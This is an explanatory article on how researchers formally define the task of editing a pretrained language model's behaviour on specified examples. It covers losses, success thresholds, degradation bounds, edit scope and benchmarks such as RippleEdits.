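# Formal setups for editing a pretrained model's behaviour on specified examples

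## What does it mean to edit a pretrained model?

Model editing means changing what a trained machine-learning model does on a few specified inputs while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Most work on it concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers first train these models on a very large amount of text, a costly stage called pretraining. The resulting models contain flaws such as wrong or outdated facts, private information and stereotypes, and retraining a whole model to remove one of them makes little sense. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, counted at least 17 papers on the problem from 2023 alone, but called its conceptual foundations shaky.

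In *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) start with a model that gives the wrong capital for Mauritius. The developer wants to write one sentence, *The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis*, and have the model give the right city from then on, without changing anything else about the model. The case is realistic, because Hewitt and colleagues report that models with around six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, also called weights) fail on the capitals of rarer countries.

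### What a language model computes

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is *So long and thanks for*, and the model gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

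The text so far is the prefix, x, and a candidate for what comes next is a continuation, y. The probability of a continuation with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. For example, if the model gives *Port* a probability of 0.1 after *The capital of Mauritius is*, and then gives *Louis* a probability of 0.8 after *Port*, the probability of *Port Louis* is 0.08. Before any edit, the model has parameters θ0, and the probabilities it assigns to text form the pretrained distribution, p_θ0. An edit changes the parameters to θ and the distribution to p_θ.

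Researchers usually work with the negative logarithm of the probability, −log p_θ(y | x), known as the negative log-likelihood. This loss is zero when the model assigns the continuation a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.08 gives a loss of about 2.5, and an edit that raises the probability to 0.45 lowers the loss to about 0.8. The average loss over all the tokens in a large corpus measures how well the model predicts ordinary writing.

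The average loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. To compare two models across all the possible continuations, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over every possible y.

Suppose only two continuations can follow some prefix, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An edit meant for a different prefix shifts these to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069, or about 0.037. If the edit had instead changed them to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence would be 0.368, ten times as large. The divergence is zero only when the edited model gives the same probabilities as the original.

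Swapping P and Q changes the result, from 0.037 to 0.044 in the first example, and papers on editing use different orders. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) puts the original model first, which heavily penalizes an edit that lowers the probability of continuations that were likely under the original. Hewitt and colleagues put the edited model first, which heavily penalizes an edit that adds probability to continuations that had almost none under the original.

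### Fine-tuning and forgetting

The obvious way to teach the model about Port Louis is fine-tuning, which continues training on the new sentence, adjusting the weights slightly at each step to lower the loss. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that means updating 175 billion weights and keeping a separate copy of the whole model for each task.

Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation in *LoRA* (2021), a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer weights. A network stores most of its weights in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W0, of size d × k, and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, of sizes d × r and r × k, with r very small. Only A and B change during training, and B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. In GPT-3 a matrix can measure 12,288 by 12,288, about 151 million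 entries; with r = 2, A and B together have 49,152. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind once the data exceed what the thin matrices can hold. Changing a single fact, such as a country's capital, takes far less than that capacity.

An update with few parameters can still have many side effects. The altered layer computes W0x + BAx, where x is here the vector of numbers that reaches the layer. The extra term changes the output for every such vector except those that BA sends to zero, so its effect isn't limited to text about Mauritius. Sinitsin and colleagues note that in most neural network designs, the prediction for one input depends on all the parameters, so an update that corrects one prediction can spoil others.

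Catastrophic forgetting is the damage that training on something new does to a network's earlier abilities. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, treat it as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. They trained a language model with two million parameters to add three-digit numbers, then reverse digits, then sort them, and finally add modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the previous ones collapsed. In a more realistic test, they pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on general web text and then fine-tuned it on mathematical text. In this test, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports severe forgetting under standard LoRA, in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the forgetting seemed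 to get worse with model size.

Forgetting is not inevitable. Marek and colleagues nearly eliminated it, in models with spare capacity, by adding a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, measured on text the original model had generated. But preventing forgetting requires a training objective that contains some information about the old behaviour, and the sentence about Port Louis contains none.

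Evidence is mixed on whether a developer can use the new data alone to estimate how much fine-tuning has damaged a model's other behaviour. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much the model forgot. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) later tested this relationship and found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six data points for each combination of model and task. For now, it seems safer to measure behaviour outside the edit directly.

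### Retraining, adapting and prompting

Sinitsin and colleagues discuss two workarounds that practitioners were already using for single mistakes. One is to retrain from scratch on the original data plus examples that correct the error, which takes a lot of compute. The other is a lookup table that replaces the model's output on the problem inputs. The table takes little compute and leaves all other outputs unchanged, but it fails when the input changes slightly. A table with an entry for *The capital of Mauritius is* won't correct the model's answer when a user asks which city is the capital of Mauritius.

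Editing also has a different aim from most fine-tuning, even when the code is the same. A developer who fine-tunes a model on legal documents wants it to handle them better, and will usually accept some change in its behaviour elsewhere. Hewitt and colleagues describe editing as repairing what pretraining left wrong, rather than specialising the model. They want the edited model to give the right city when a text calls for one, without becoming more likely to produce sentences of the form *The capital of X is Y*. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, similarly distinguish editing, which changes what a model does within a task it has already learned, from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one new task after another.

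The remaining alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and put the correction in the prompt. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes the context and the network's internal activity but not its parameters, so the correction lasts only as long as it stays in the input. Papers differ on whether this counts as editing. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) counts it, treating prompt changes and parameter changes as two ways of modifying a model. Hewitt and colleagues set it aside because a model can use only a limited amount of context well.

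Putting a new fact in the prompt can change more unrelated answers than editing the model's weights does. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared editing methods on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. On a set of factual questions, a method that places the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt produced the requested answer 99.96% of the time, but only 59% of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. ROME, which rewrites one of the model's weight matrices, scored 99% on both measures.

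### Why "change nothing else" needs a definition

The developer's instruction was to correct the model's answer about the capital of Mauritius and change nothing else. Very different models could arguably satisfy this instruction, even though it sounds precise.

A model trained to complete "the capital of Mauritius is" with *Port Louis* might learn that sentence but get every paraphrase wrong. Another might say *Port Louis* whenever Mauritius comes up, even when the question is about its currency. Both fit the training sentence perfectly. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general form in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. The edit data determine the model's probabilities only after prefixes that occur in those data. Two models that match after those prefixes have the same loss, even if they differ everywhere else. Which one an editing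 method produces depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one solution among the many that fit. Ye and colleagues think researchers understand these biases poorly.

The second of those two models resembles some real edited models. Ye and colleagues applied MEMIT, a method that changes weights in selected middle layers, to three language models and then asked about a different property of the edited subject. In 70% to 75% of cases, the models favoured the newly inserted answer, which was wrong for that question.

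More data would narrow the choice, but somebody still has to decide what the right behaviour is, and sometimes nobody knows. Hase and colleagues ask what should follow from an edit that makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots. They could both be American, Canadian, or from some third country, and the edit doesn't determine which. In a milder example, a British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, but the edit doesn't specify where the prime minister lives instead. "Change nothing else" is therefore wrong if taken literally, since some other answers ought to change, and it may be impossible to list them.

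The word "fix" is also unclear. Suppose that after the edit, the model continues *The capital of Mauritius is* with *Port Louis* at a probability of 0.30 and *the* at 0.35, because many good sentences start that way. Yao and colleagues would not count this edit as reliable, because they require the wanted answer to be the most probable one, but Hewitt and colleagues would count it as a success, because they require a probability of only at least 0.20 in this case.

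A usable definition of editing also needs a way to measure changes in behaviour that the edit is meant to leave alone. In the earlier example, the probabilities of two continuations moved from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2. A developer who counts changed top answers would find no change, but the KL divergence is 0.037. The definition also needs a tolerance, because requiring zero divergence everywhere would rule out nearly any change to the weights.

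### The general template

A formal setup for editing specifies four things before anyone runs an experiment: a starting model, the wanted change (usually described through examples), a test of whether the edited model has made that change, and a limit on how much the model may change otherwise. Mazzia and colleagues define editing as a function that takes a starting model and a pair (an input and the output it should have) and returns an edited model. They treat the test and the limit as properties that the edited model should satisfy. Hewitt and colleagues' canonical-examples setting, which allows one simple example for each wanted behaviour, specifies all four parts.

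Mazzia and colleagues trace the problem of model editing to Sinitsin and colleagues, who worked on image classification and machine translation. Sinitsin and colleagues defined an editor as a procedure that takes a model's parameters and a constraint expressing the correction, and returns new parameters. They required an editor to be reliable, meaning that the new parameters satisfy the constraint; local, meaning that it affects the model's other outputs as little as possible; and efficient, meaning that it uses little time and memory.

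Their experiments show why reliability isn't enough. They took an image classifier with an error rate of 6.3% and made 1,000 separate edits, each of which assigned a random label to one test image. Two standard gradient-based optimisers, Adam and RMSProp, succeeded on every edit within ten steps. But an edit changed the error rate on the whole test set by an average of 1.77 percentage points with RMSProp and 19.4 points with Adam. A test of success alone would have missed this difference. The edits were not realistic corrections, though, because most random labels are wrong.

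Sinitsin and colleagues rejected the lookup table because it fails on paraphrases, but their three requirements still allow an editor whose new parameters behave like one. Such an editor would meet all three by efficiently correcting the output for the exact input and changing no others. Later definitions also require generality, which Mazzia and colleagues define as giving the new answer on inputs similar to the edited one. Mazzia and colleagues also observe that academic work tends to disregard efficiency, although it is one of the main reasons to edit a model.

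## What does a complete formal setup contain?

Hewitt and colleagues define every part of their canonical-examples setting, which makes it a good one to examine in detail. Other researchers define the same parts differently or leave some of them undefined.

### The starting model and the edit set

The setting begins with the pretrained distribution, p_θ0. Because the setting defines a model only by the probabilities it assigns to text, any new distribution counts as an edited model, however the developer produced it. Hewitt and colleagues use this freedom in one experiment to improve a large model without changing its weights. Each time the large model predicts a token, they adjust its prediction by the difference between the predictions of an edited and an unedited copy of a model 35 times smaller.

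The wanted changes go into the edit set:

T = { (x_i, yA_i, yB_i, L_i) }, for i = 1, …, m.

Each entry has a prefix x, at least one of the continuations yA and yB, and a loss function L. In the entry for Mauritius, x is *The capital of Mauritius is*, yA is *Port Louis*, and there is no yB. The loss function turns the model's probabilities for the continuations into a number that falls as the behaviour improves.

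Each entry contains only these strings and the loss. MEMIT also requires the words that name the edit's subject to be marked. Hewitt and colleagues don't assume that anyone will mark them, because they expect the plainer format to apply more widely. T contains all the edits, between 20 and 1,053 in their datasets, and a single edited model has to incorporate every one.

### Four kinds of loss

The developer minimises the negative log-likelihood, −log p_θ(yA | x), to raise the probability of a continuation, as in the Port Louis example.

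To lower a probability, the developer drops the minus sign and minimises log p_θ(yB | x). For the stereotype *An aspect of researchers is coldhearted*, the loss is −4.6 if the model gives *coldhearted* a probability of 0.01, and −6.9 if it gives 0.001. The loss has no minimum, so training can always reduce it further by shrinking a probability that is already tiny. The loss also doesn't depend on where the removed probability goes, so a model that switches from *coldhearted* to *heartless* can have the same loss as one that has dropped the stereotype.

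For balancing two continuations, the loss is |log p_θ(yB | x) − log p_θ(yA | x)|, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller. After *The nurse said*, the loss is zero when *she* and *he* are equally likely, whether each has probability 0.2 or 0.002. Hewitt and colleagues note that the task doesn't require either pronoun to be likely.

Sometimes the only requirement is that one continuation be more probable than another. For example, after *The pilots*, *screen incoming flight data* should be more probable than *screens incoming flight data*. The loss is −log( p_θ(yA | x) / p_θ(yB | x) ), where yA is the correct form and yB is the incorrect one. It is zero when the two forms are equally likely and −1.39 when the correct form is four times as likely, and it keeps falling as the ratio grows.

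The standard MEMIT code stops optimizing on an example once its loss drops below 0.05. This threshold doesn't suit losses that have no lower limit, because they may already be negative. Hewitt and colleagues therefore lowered it to −50 for the two datasets that use such losses.

All the examples in each of their datasets share one loss, but the definition gives each example its own loss. A single edit set could therefore use one example to teach the model a country's capital and another to suppress a stereotype.

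### The evaluation set and the success threshold

The evaluation set has the same form as the edit set, with a success threshold added to each example:

E = { (x_i, yA_i, yB_i, L_i, δ_i) }, for i = 1, …, n.

The texts in E, though, are more complex than the simple statements in T. For Romania, the canonical example is *The capital of Romania is Bucuresti*, and the evaluation text is a paragraph about the country's culture and architecture that mentions the capital only at the end.

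*Teaching language models with canonical examples*, the workshop abstract that first set out the task, motivates it by the difficulty of getting a model to generalise robustly from a behaviour that is easy to write down. Hewitt and colleagues compare the gap between T and E to the gap between simulation and the real world when training robots. They test only on E, so a model that learns only to recite the canonical sentence gets no credit.

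"More complex" often means longer. In the test data, the statements about capitals average about 10 tokens, while the evaluation paragraphs average about 110. But for stereotypes, the training and evaluation texts are about equally long, and for recent people and events, the evaluation texts are shorter. In those cases, the texts differ in how natural the writing is and where it comes from.

Hewitt and colleagues also use separate examples for development and the final test. They choose settings such as the learning rate on one pair of T and E, then make the edit from a new T and judge it on a new E. They thought that if they changed only E, they might tune a method to one particular list of canonical examples.

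The success indicator for an evaluation example is

s_i = 1 if L_i(x_i, yA_i, yB_i) < δ_i, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the correct answer for the example is a capital city and δ = −log 0.2, or about 1.61. If the edited model gives the capital a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.00 and the edit fails. At a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39 and the edit succeeds.

For a pair of pronouns, Hewitt and colleagues set the threshold δ to log 1.5, or about 0.41. If *she* has a probability of 0.30 and *he* 0.10, the loss is log 3, about 1.10, and the example fails. If *she* has 0.22 and *he* 0.18, the loss is log 1.22, about 0.20, and the example passes.

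The alternative to a threshold is the top-answer test, used by Yao and colleagues and by Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. The latter count an edit as successful on *Who is the prime minister of the UK?* if the new answer, *Boris Johnson*, becomes the model's most probable one. This seems reasonable for a question, which calls for an answer. Hewitt and colleagues test in running text, where it is unclear how much probability a statement of fact deserves compared with words such as *the* or *near*. A threshold lets the correct city pass even if those words are more probable.

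Hewitt and colleagues say that the loss threshold δ should come with the dataset and reflect prior knowledge about what loss is acceptable, which still allows a wide range of values. For their dataset of recently prominent people and things, they require a probability of 5%. *WISE* (2024) and *MEMOIR* (2025), two later papers on applying long series of edits to one model, reuse this dataset with δ = −log 0.8, or a probability of 80%. Both justify this threshold by pointing out that many other continuations are plausible. But this seems to be an argument for requiring a low probability, since a good model has little reason to put 80% of its probability on one continuation if many are acceptable.

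The choice of threshold probably affects the scores greatly. Before any edit, GPT-J passes 47.8% of the tests in Hewitt and colleagues' version and 21% in the version that *MEMOIR* uses. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because the continuations also changed, from single named entities to longer Wikipedia passages.

### Hard negatives

A model could do well on E by applying the edit too widely, for example by naming the capital whenever a text about Mauritius calls for a city. Hewitt and colleagues therefore add a set of hard negatives,

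H = { (x_i, y_i) }, for i = 1, …, m_H,

where y_i is the true continuation of a text to which the edit should not apply. One of their examples describes Japan's preserved temples and leads up to the city of Kyoto. A model that has learned to follow every mention of Japan with *Tokyo* will do badly on it.

Some of these texts test a different property of something in the edit set, as the Kyoto example does. The rest are about similar things that the edit set leaves out, such as companies whose chief executives the developer never mentioned.

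For each hard negative, they compute the negative log-likelihood of the true continuation before and after the edit, and report the average change. They set no threshold because it was less clear to them how much deviation to allow. They also decided against requiring the edited model to keep the original probabilities on these texts, because they see no reason to count it as harm if an edit makes the model better at predicting Kyoto.

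### The degradation ball and the objective

The limit on other change uses a general corpus, G, which in these experiments is a portion of OpenWebText, an open collection of text from web pages. The degradation ball contains every model whose average loss on G is at most 1 + ε times the original model's:

B_ε = { p_θ : average of −log p_θ(x) over G ≤ (1 + ε) × average of −log p_θ0(x) over G }.

Hewitt and colleagues set ε to 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001. If the original model has an average loss of 3, the edited model's loss can be at most 3.003, 3.0003 or 3.00003. They consider the stricter limits arguably the most important, since the aim is to change the model as little as possible.

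They bound the ratio of the two losses rather than the difference because a given difference means more for a better model. For example, they consider a difference of 0.01 more meaningful at a loss of 2.3, where it is 0.43% of the loss, than at 3.4, where it is 0.29%. With ε = 0.0001, the better model's loss may rise by only 0.00023, while the other's may rise by 0.00034.

The ball B_ε sets only an upper limit on the average loss, so a model inside it can still differ greatly from the original on particular inputs. Hewitt and colleagues also add a KL-divergence penalty to training, computed on different text from G, so a method can't stay in the ball merely by fitting G. To enforce the limit, they train for up to ten passes over T and keep the last version that is still inside the ball.

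The complete task is then to take p_θ0 and T and return a model that solves

maximise (1/n) Σ s_i over E, subject to p_θ ∈ B_ε.

Fixing ε makes the comparison between methods fair, because otherwise a method could succeed more often on E by doing more damage elsewhere. The objective differs from what most of the methods minimise in training, which is the average loss on T plus any penalty. Raising a capital's probability from 0.25 to 0.9 lowers the training loss considerably but doesn't improve the final score.

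The objective doesn't include H. *Teaching language models with canonical examples* required an edited model to do well on hard negatives, generalise to natural text and stay within the loss bound. In the later paper, Hewitt and colleagues report the results on H for the best-performing models, but a bad result doesn't disqualify a model.

### The six datasets

Hewitt and colleagues apply the setting to six datasets, some new and some adapted from earlier work. The table gives the sizes of the test versions and each threshold as printed in the paper.

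| Dataset | Examples in T / E | Stated requirement | δ | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country–capital | 119 / 583 | At least 20% on the capital | −log 0.2 | Other cities in the same countries |
| Company–CEO | 86 / 403 | At least 5% on the CEO's name | −log 0.05 | CEOs of companies not in T |
| Stereoset | 1,053 / 1,053 | Less than 0.1% on the stereotype | log 0.001 | Definitions of the same groups |
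| Gender bias | 20 / 360 | *He* and *she* within a factor of 1.5 | log 1.5 | Pronouns that the text has already settled |
| Temporal | 76 / 486 | At least 5% on the named entity | −log 0.05 | Older facts about entities not in T |
| Hard syntax | 240 / 360 | Correct verb form 16 times as likely | log 16 | Ordinary sentences with the same subjects and verbs |

Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 write the evaluation paragraphs for the capitals. They prompted it to mention the country, bring up the idea of the capital, and make clear that the name was coming. The paragraph on Romania ends with *lies the city of*, after which *the* and *near* are no longer sensible continuations. The 20% threshold is therefore more lenient in such paragraphs than after *The capital of Romania is*.

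The company dataset has the same format and covers part of the Fortune 500. Chief executives change often and are harder for pretrained models to recall than capitals. The hard negatives test whether the edited model has started naming the executives in T as the heads of other companies.

The temporal dataset covers people and things that became prominent, or changed in relevance, after 2019. Its examples are canonical only in a loose sense, since each is a whole paragraph about the subject written by a language model, averaging 137 tokens. Hewitt and colleagues describe these paragraphs as noisy but possibly useful. The tests come from the opening of the subject's Wikipedia page. In one test for the singer Phoebe Bridgers, the text stops after *Born in* and the expected continuation is *Pasadena*. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the training paragraph contains the tested fact, so an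 edit could fail because the information was missing.

Stereoset is a collection of social groups and the stereotypes attached to them. Hewitt and colleagues chose it over similar collections partly because they could cleanly separate the stereotypical word from the rest of the sentence. They train on a fixed template and test on Stereoset's own sentences, such as *Researchers can be coldhearted*. Hard negatives were difficult to construct for this dataset, so they used dictionary definitions of the groups. They concede that no definition is perfect, but a model that gets much worse at predicting even a rough definition of *manager* has probably over-applied the edit.

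The gender dataset takes its career nouns from the earlier WinoBias dataset and extends a test from *Backpack Language Models* (2023), which introduced the Backpack as an alternative to the Transformer. That test measured bias by dividing the larger of the two pronoun probabilities by the smaller and averaging this ratio over many prompts. The balance loss on a single prompt is the logarithm of the same ratio. An unedited Transformer averaged 7.02 and an unedited Backpack 4.34, so a limit of 1.5 requires a large change. In the hard negatives, the text has already referred to the nurse as *her*, and the model should go on to use *she*. These examples check that the edit hasn't taught the model to ignore what the text has established.

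The syntax dataset tests whether verbs agree with their subjects. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, found that models score up to 40% better on verbs to which they assign high probability in context, which suggests that tests on common verbs overestimate their ability. Hewitt and colleagues use rare verbs that models often get wrong. They train on short sentences such as the one about the pilots and test on more complex constructions, which they expanded from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018). In *The author that likes the assistants screens new documentaries frequently*, for example, the verb *screens* has to agree with *author*, despite the plural *assistants* right before it.

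### A sign error in the syntax threshold

The printed threshold for the syntax dataset, δ = log 16 (about +2.77), doesn't match the stated requirement. The loss is −log( p_θ(yA | x) / p_θ(yB | x) ), where yA is the correct form and yB is the incorrect one. If the correct form is exactly 16 times as likely as the incorrect one, the loss is −log 16, or about −2.77.

An example passes when its loss is below δ, so with the printed value of δ, any example whose ratio of correct to incorrect probability is above 1/16 passes. If the model gave the incorrect form a probability of 0.10 and the correct form 0.01, the loss would be log 10, about 2.30, and the example would pass. The 16-to-1 requirement needs δ = −log 16.

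This is most likely an error in the text, not the experiments. The paper's prose describes the loss as the difference in log-likelihood between the correct and incorrect forms, and log 16 is the right threshold for that quantity if an example passes when the difference is *above* it. The results also suggest that the experiments used this stricter test. Before any editing, the Backpack passes 56.4% of the syntax examples and GPT-J passes 54.5%. Under the printed threshold, GPT-J would have had to give the wrong verb form at least 16 times the probability of the correct one in nearly half the sentences, which is hard to believe of a six-billion-parameter model.

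The Stereoset threshold is also negative, but its sign is correct because the loss is log p_θ(yB | x), which is below log 0.001 exactly when the probability is below 0.001.

### Other specifications

Mitchell and colleagues define the task for one correction at a time, where a correction is a single input and its desired output. They use a simpler evaluation set, the equivalence neighbourhood, which contains the input and its rephrasings. For the question about the prime minister, it might include *Who is the UK PM?* Their success score is the proportion of inputs in this set for which the desired output is the most probable.

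To measure change beyond the intended edit, they sample inputs at random, such as a question about which team Messi plays for, and compute the average KL divergence from the original model to the edited one. They call an editor local if this number is small, but don't set a threshold. The measure counts both improvements and deteriorations on unrelated inputs as change, whereas Hewitt and colleagues would welcome the improvements.

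A more recent specification resembles B_ε more closely. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, write the problem as

minimise L_edit(θ), subject to d( L_cap(θ), L_cap(θ0) ) ≤ ε.

Here L_edit is the loss on the edits, L_cap is the average loss on a capability set, and d measures the distance between the old and new values of L_cap. The capability set is reference data that stands in for the abilities worth keeping, so the developer can include mathematics problems or instructions as well as general text. If d is the absolute difference, the limit also excludes a model whose loss on the capability set *falls* by more than ε, whereas Hewitt and colleagues' ball would allow it.

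The two formulations also measure success differently. Hewitt and colleagues count how many examples in a separate set pass a threshold. Ikram and colleagues minimise a continuous loss on the edit data itself, so their formal problem has no term for paraphrases. A model that corrected only the exact inputs in the edit data could be an optimal solution, much like the lookup table that Sinitsin and colleagues rejected. Ikram and colleagues do want edits to carry over to rephrased questions, but they check for this only in their experiments.

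## Which inputs should an edit affect?

When Boris Johnson replaced Theresa May as UK prime minister in 2019, language models trained before the change became wrong on more than one question. The edit scope is the set of inputs for which a correction should change the model's output. Hewitt and colleagues don't define this set explicitly for their canonical examples, but they sample from inside it with the evaluation set and from outside it with the hard negatives. Other researchers include at least part of the scope in the description of the edit.

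### Four descriptions of one fact

Sinitsin and colleagues describe an edit as a constraint on the new parameters, l_e(θ) ≤ 0. For classification they use

l_e(θ) = max_y log p_θ(y | x) − log p_θ(y_ref | x),

where x is the input and y_ref is the answer it should have. Suppose that for *Who is the prime minister of the UK?* the model gives *Theresa May* a probability of 0.5 and *Boris Johnson* 0.3. Then l_e is log(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51, and the constraint fails. It holds only once *Boris Johnson* is the most probable answer, at which point l_e is exactly zero.

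This notation lets a developer write a constraint that covers a hundred questions, but the constraint doesn't extend to any question the developer left out. The locality requirement also discourages an edit from changing the answers to paraphrases. Sinitsin and colleagues measure locality as the share of predictions that change on a control set. If *Who is the UK PM?* were in that set, a model that correctly switched to *Boris Johnson* would score worse than one that kept *Theresa May*.

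*Fast Model Editing at Scale*, by Mitchell and colleagues, specifies an edit as an input paired with its desired output. The edit should also apply to an equivalence neighbourhood of that input, which includes paraphrases such as *Who is the UK PM?* Each input in the neighbourhood has its own desired output, so in principle the neighbourhood could also include *Where is Boris Johnson prime minister?* with the answer *the UK*, but in practice it contains rephrasings. The setup tests locality on random inputs, almost all of which are unrelated to the edit. It therefore doesn't specify whether the edit should change the answer to *Who is married to the British prime minister?*, which isn't a rephrasing and will hardly ever be drawn at random.

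Most work on editing facts uses a triple (s, r, o) of a subject, a relation and an object. An edit replaces the object, as in (United Kingdom, head of government, Theresa May → Boris Johnson), and a template for each relation turns the triple into text. This format lets a program look up the new object in a knowledge graph, a database of such triples, and work out that the prime minister's spouse has changed too.

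A triple can only express a relation between two things, so it can't represent the stereotypes and verb forms in Hewitt and colleagues' datasets. It also has no place for a date, so it doesn't separate *Who is the prime minister?* from *Who was prime minister in 2018?*, whose answer should remain *Theresa May*. Relations with several correct objects are also a problem. Hase and colleagues point out that CounterFact, a popular editing dataset, has a prompt about Tom Hanks's profession with *actor* as the only label, although a Google search lists 13 professions.

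The edit descriptor, z_e, is the most flexible of the four descriptions because it can be any text. It comes from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editor SERAC. A descriptor can be a question with its answer, as before, or something like *Topic: jazz. Sentiment: positive*, which no triple could capture. Its scope, S(z_e), is the set of inputs whose true answer depends on the edit. For the prime minister example, this includes *Boris Johnson is the PM of where?* and *True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM*. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues call such inputs hard in-scope examples because the model has to reason from the edit to the right output. A hard out-of-scope example resembles the edit but should keep its old answer.

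The descriptor doesn't determine the edit's scope, though. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, so they specify the scope with two sampling procedures. I(z_e) returns in-scope inputs with their correct outputs, and O(z_e) returns inputs on which the model should behave as before. Two developers could write the same sentence about Boris Johnson but supply versions of I and O that differ on whether inputs about the prime minister's spouse are in scope. Every input is either in scope or out of it, so this setup can't express an edit that only makes something more likely.

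Deciding what goes in each set is error-prone even for plain facts. One of the paper's descriptors states that between 1995 and 2018, only seven of the 16 teams in the AFC, an American football conference, reached the Super Bowl. The paper lists as *out of scope* the claim that fewer than half of the teams did so between 1995 and 2017. But the claim follows from the descriptor, because at most seven teams could have reached it in the shorter period.

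### Testing the consequences

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) treat a model's knowledge as a graph of triples. They define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that the model has to add, modify or delete to reflect the world after the edit, and the edit's severity as the size of this set. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language spoken in Rome and many other facts, whereas giving the musician Prince another sibling would change far fewer.

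Ripple effects can be very large, so their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. It has six kinds of test, which they illustrate with an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince:

- Logical generalisation: Prince is now also a sibling of Carminowe.
- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
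- Compositionality II: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Carminowe.
- Subject aliasing: the edit also holds for the name *Prince Roger Nelson*.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
- Relation specificity: Prince's mother stays the same.

The last requirement is less obvious than it looks. Siblings often share a mother, so perhaps the edit should change the mother of one of the two men. The paper's description of how it generates test questions includes a rule that infers a person's mother from a sibling's mother. Applied to this edit, the rule would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too.

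Cohen and colleagues built the benchmark from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, using handwritten templates and rules for 54 relations. The subsets they list add up to 4,000 facts (2,000 recent, 1,000 random and 1,000 about popular subjects), although the total in the abstract is 5,000. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions. The random and popular edits are deliberately false, such as making London the capital of France.

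The evaluation covered three methods that edit weights (MEND, ROME and MEMIT) and counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, average accuracy was only 38% to 66%. In some tests, accuracy was much lower for popular subjects, whose edits have more consequences. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones.

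Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words *Imagine that*, worked better. With the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on random facts, it averaged 82.5%, against 48.7% for ROME, and scored 69.6% against 38.9% on relation specificity. Relation specificity concerns other properties of the edited subject, where Ye and colleagues found that MEMIT wrongly inserted the new answer. This may explain the apparent conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that prompting disturbs more unrelated answers than ROME does.

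RippleEdits may still make propagation look easier than it is. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) noticed that the right answer often appears word for word in the edit, so a model can answer by copying. In their test set, this was true of 1,373 of the 2,959 questions that test whether an edit has worked and propagated. When they trained all the weights of a one-billion-parameter model on each new fact, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 76.0% on the questions that allowed copying, but fell from 9.2% to 7.8% on the rest.

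They also complain that many questions concern obscure subjects. A model that doesn't know Keir Starmer's siblings can't name the prime minister's siblings, however well it has absorbed the edit. Cohen and colleagues dropped questions that the model couldn't already answer, but that gives each model a different test. Liu and colleagues instead wrote facts that connect an invented person to well-known places. After learning that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, the model has to name the currency of Jacobson's country of birth. PropMEND, which they trained to make edits spread, reached 64.0% on the kinds of entity and relation it had seen in training and 17.7% in the hardest unfamiliar setting, so it had evidently learned to propagate particular kinds of fact much better than facts in general.

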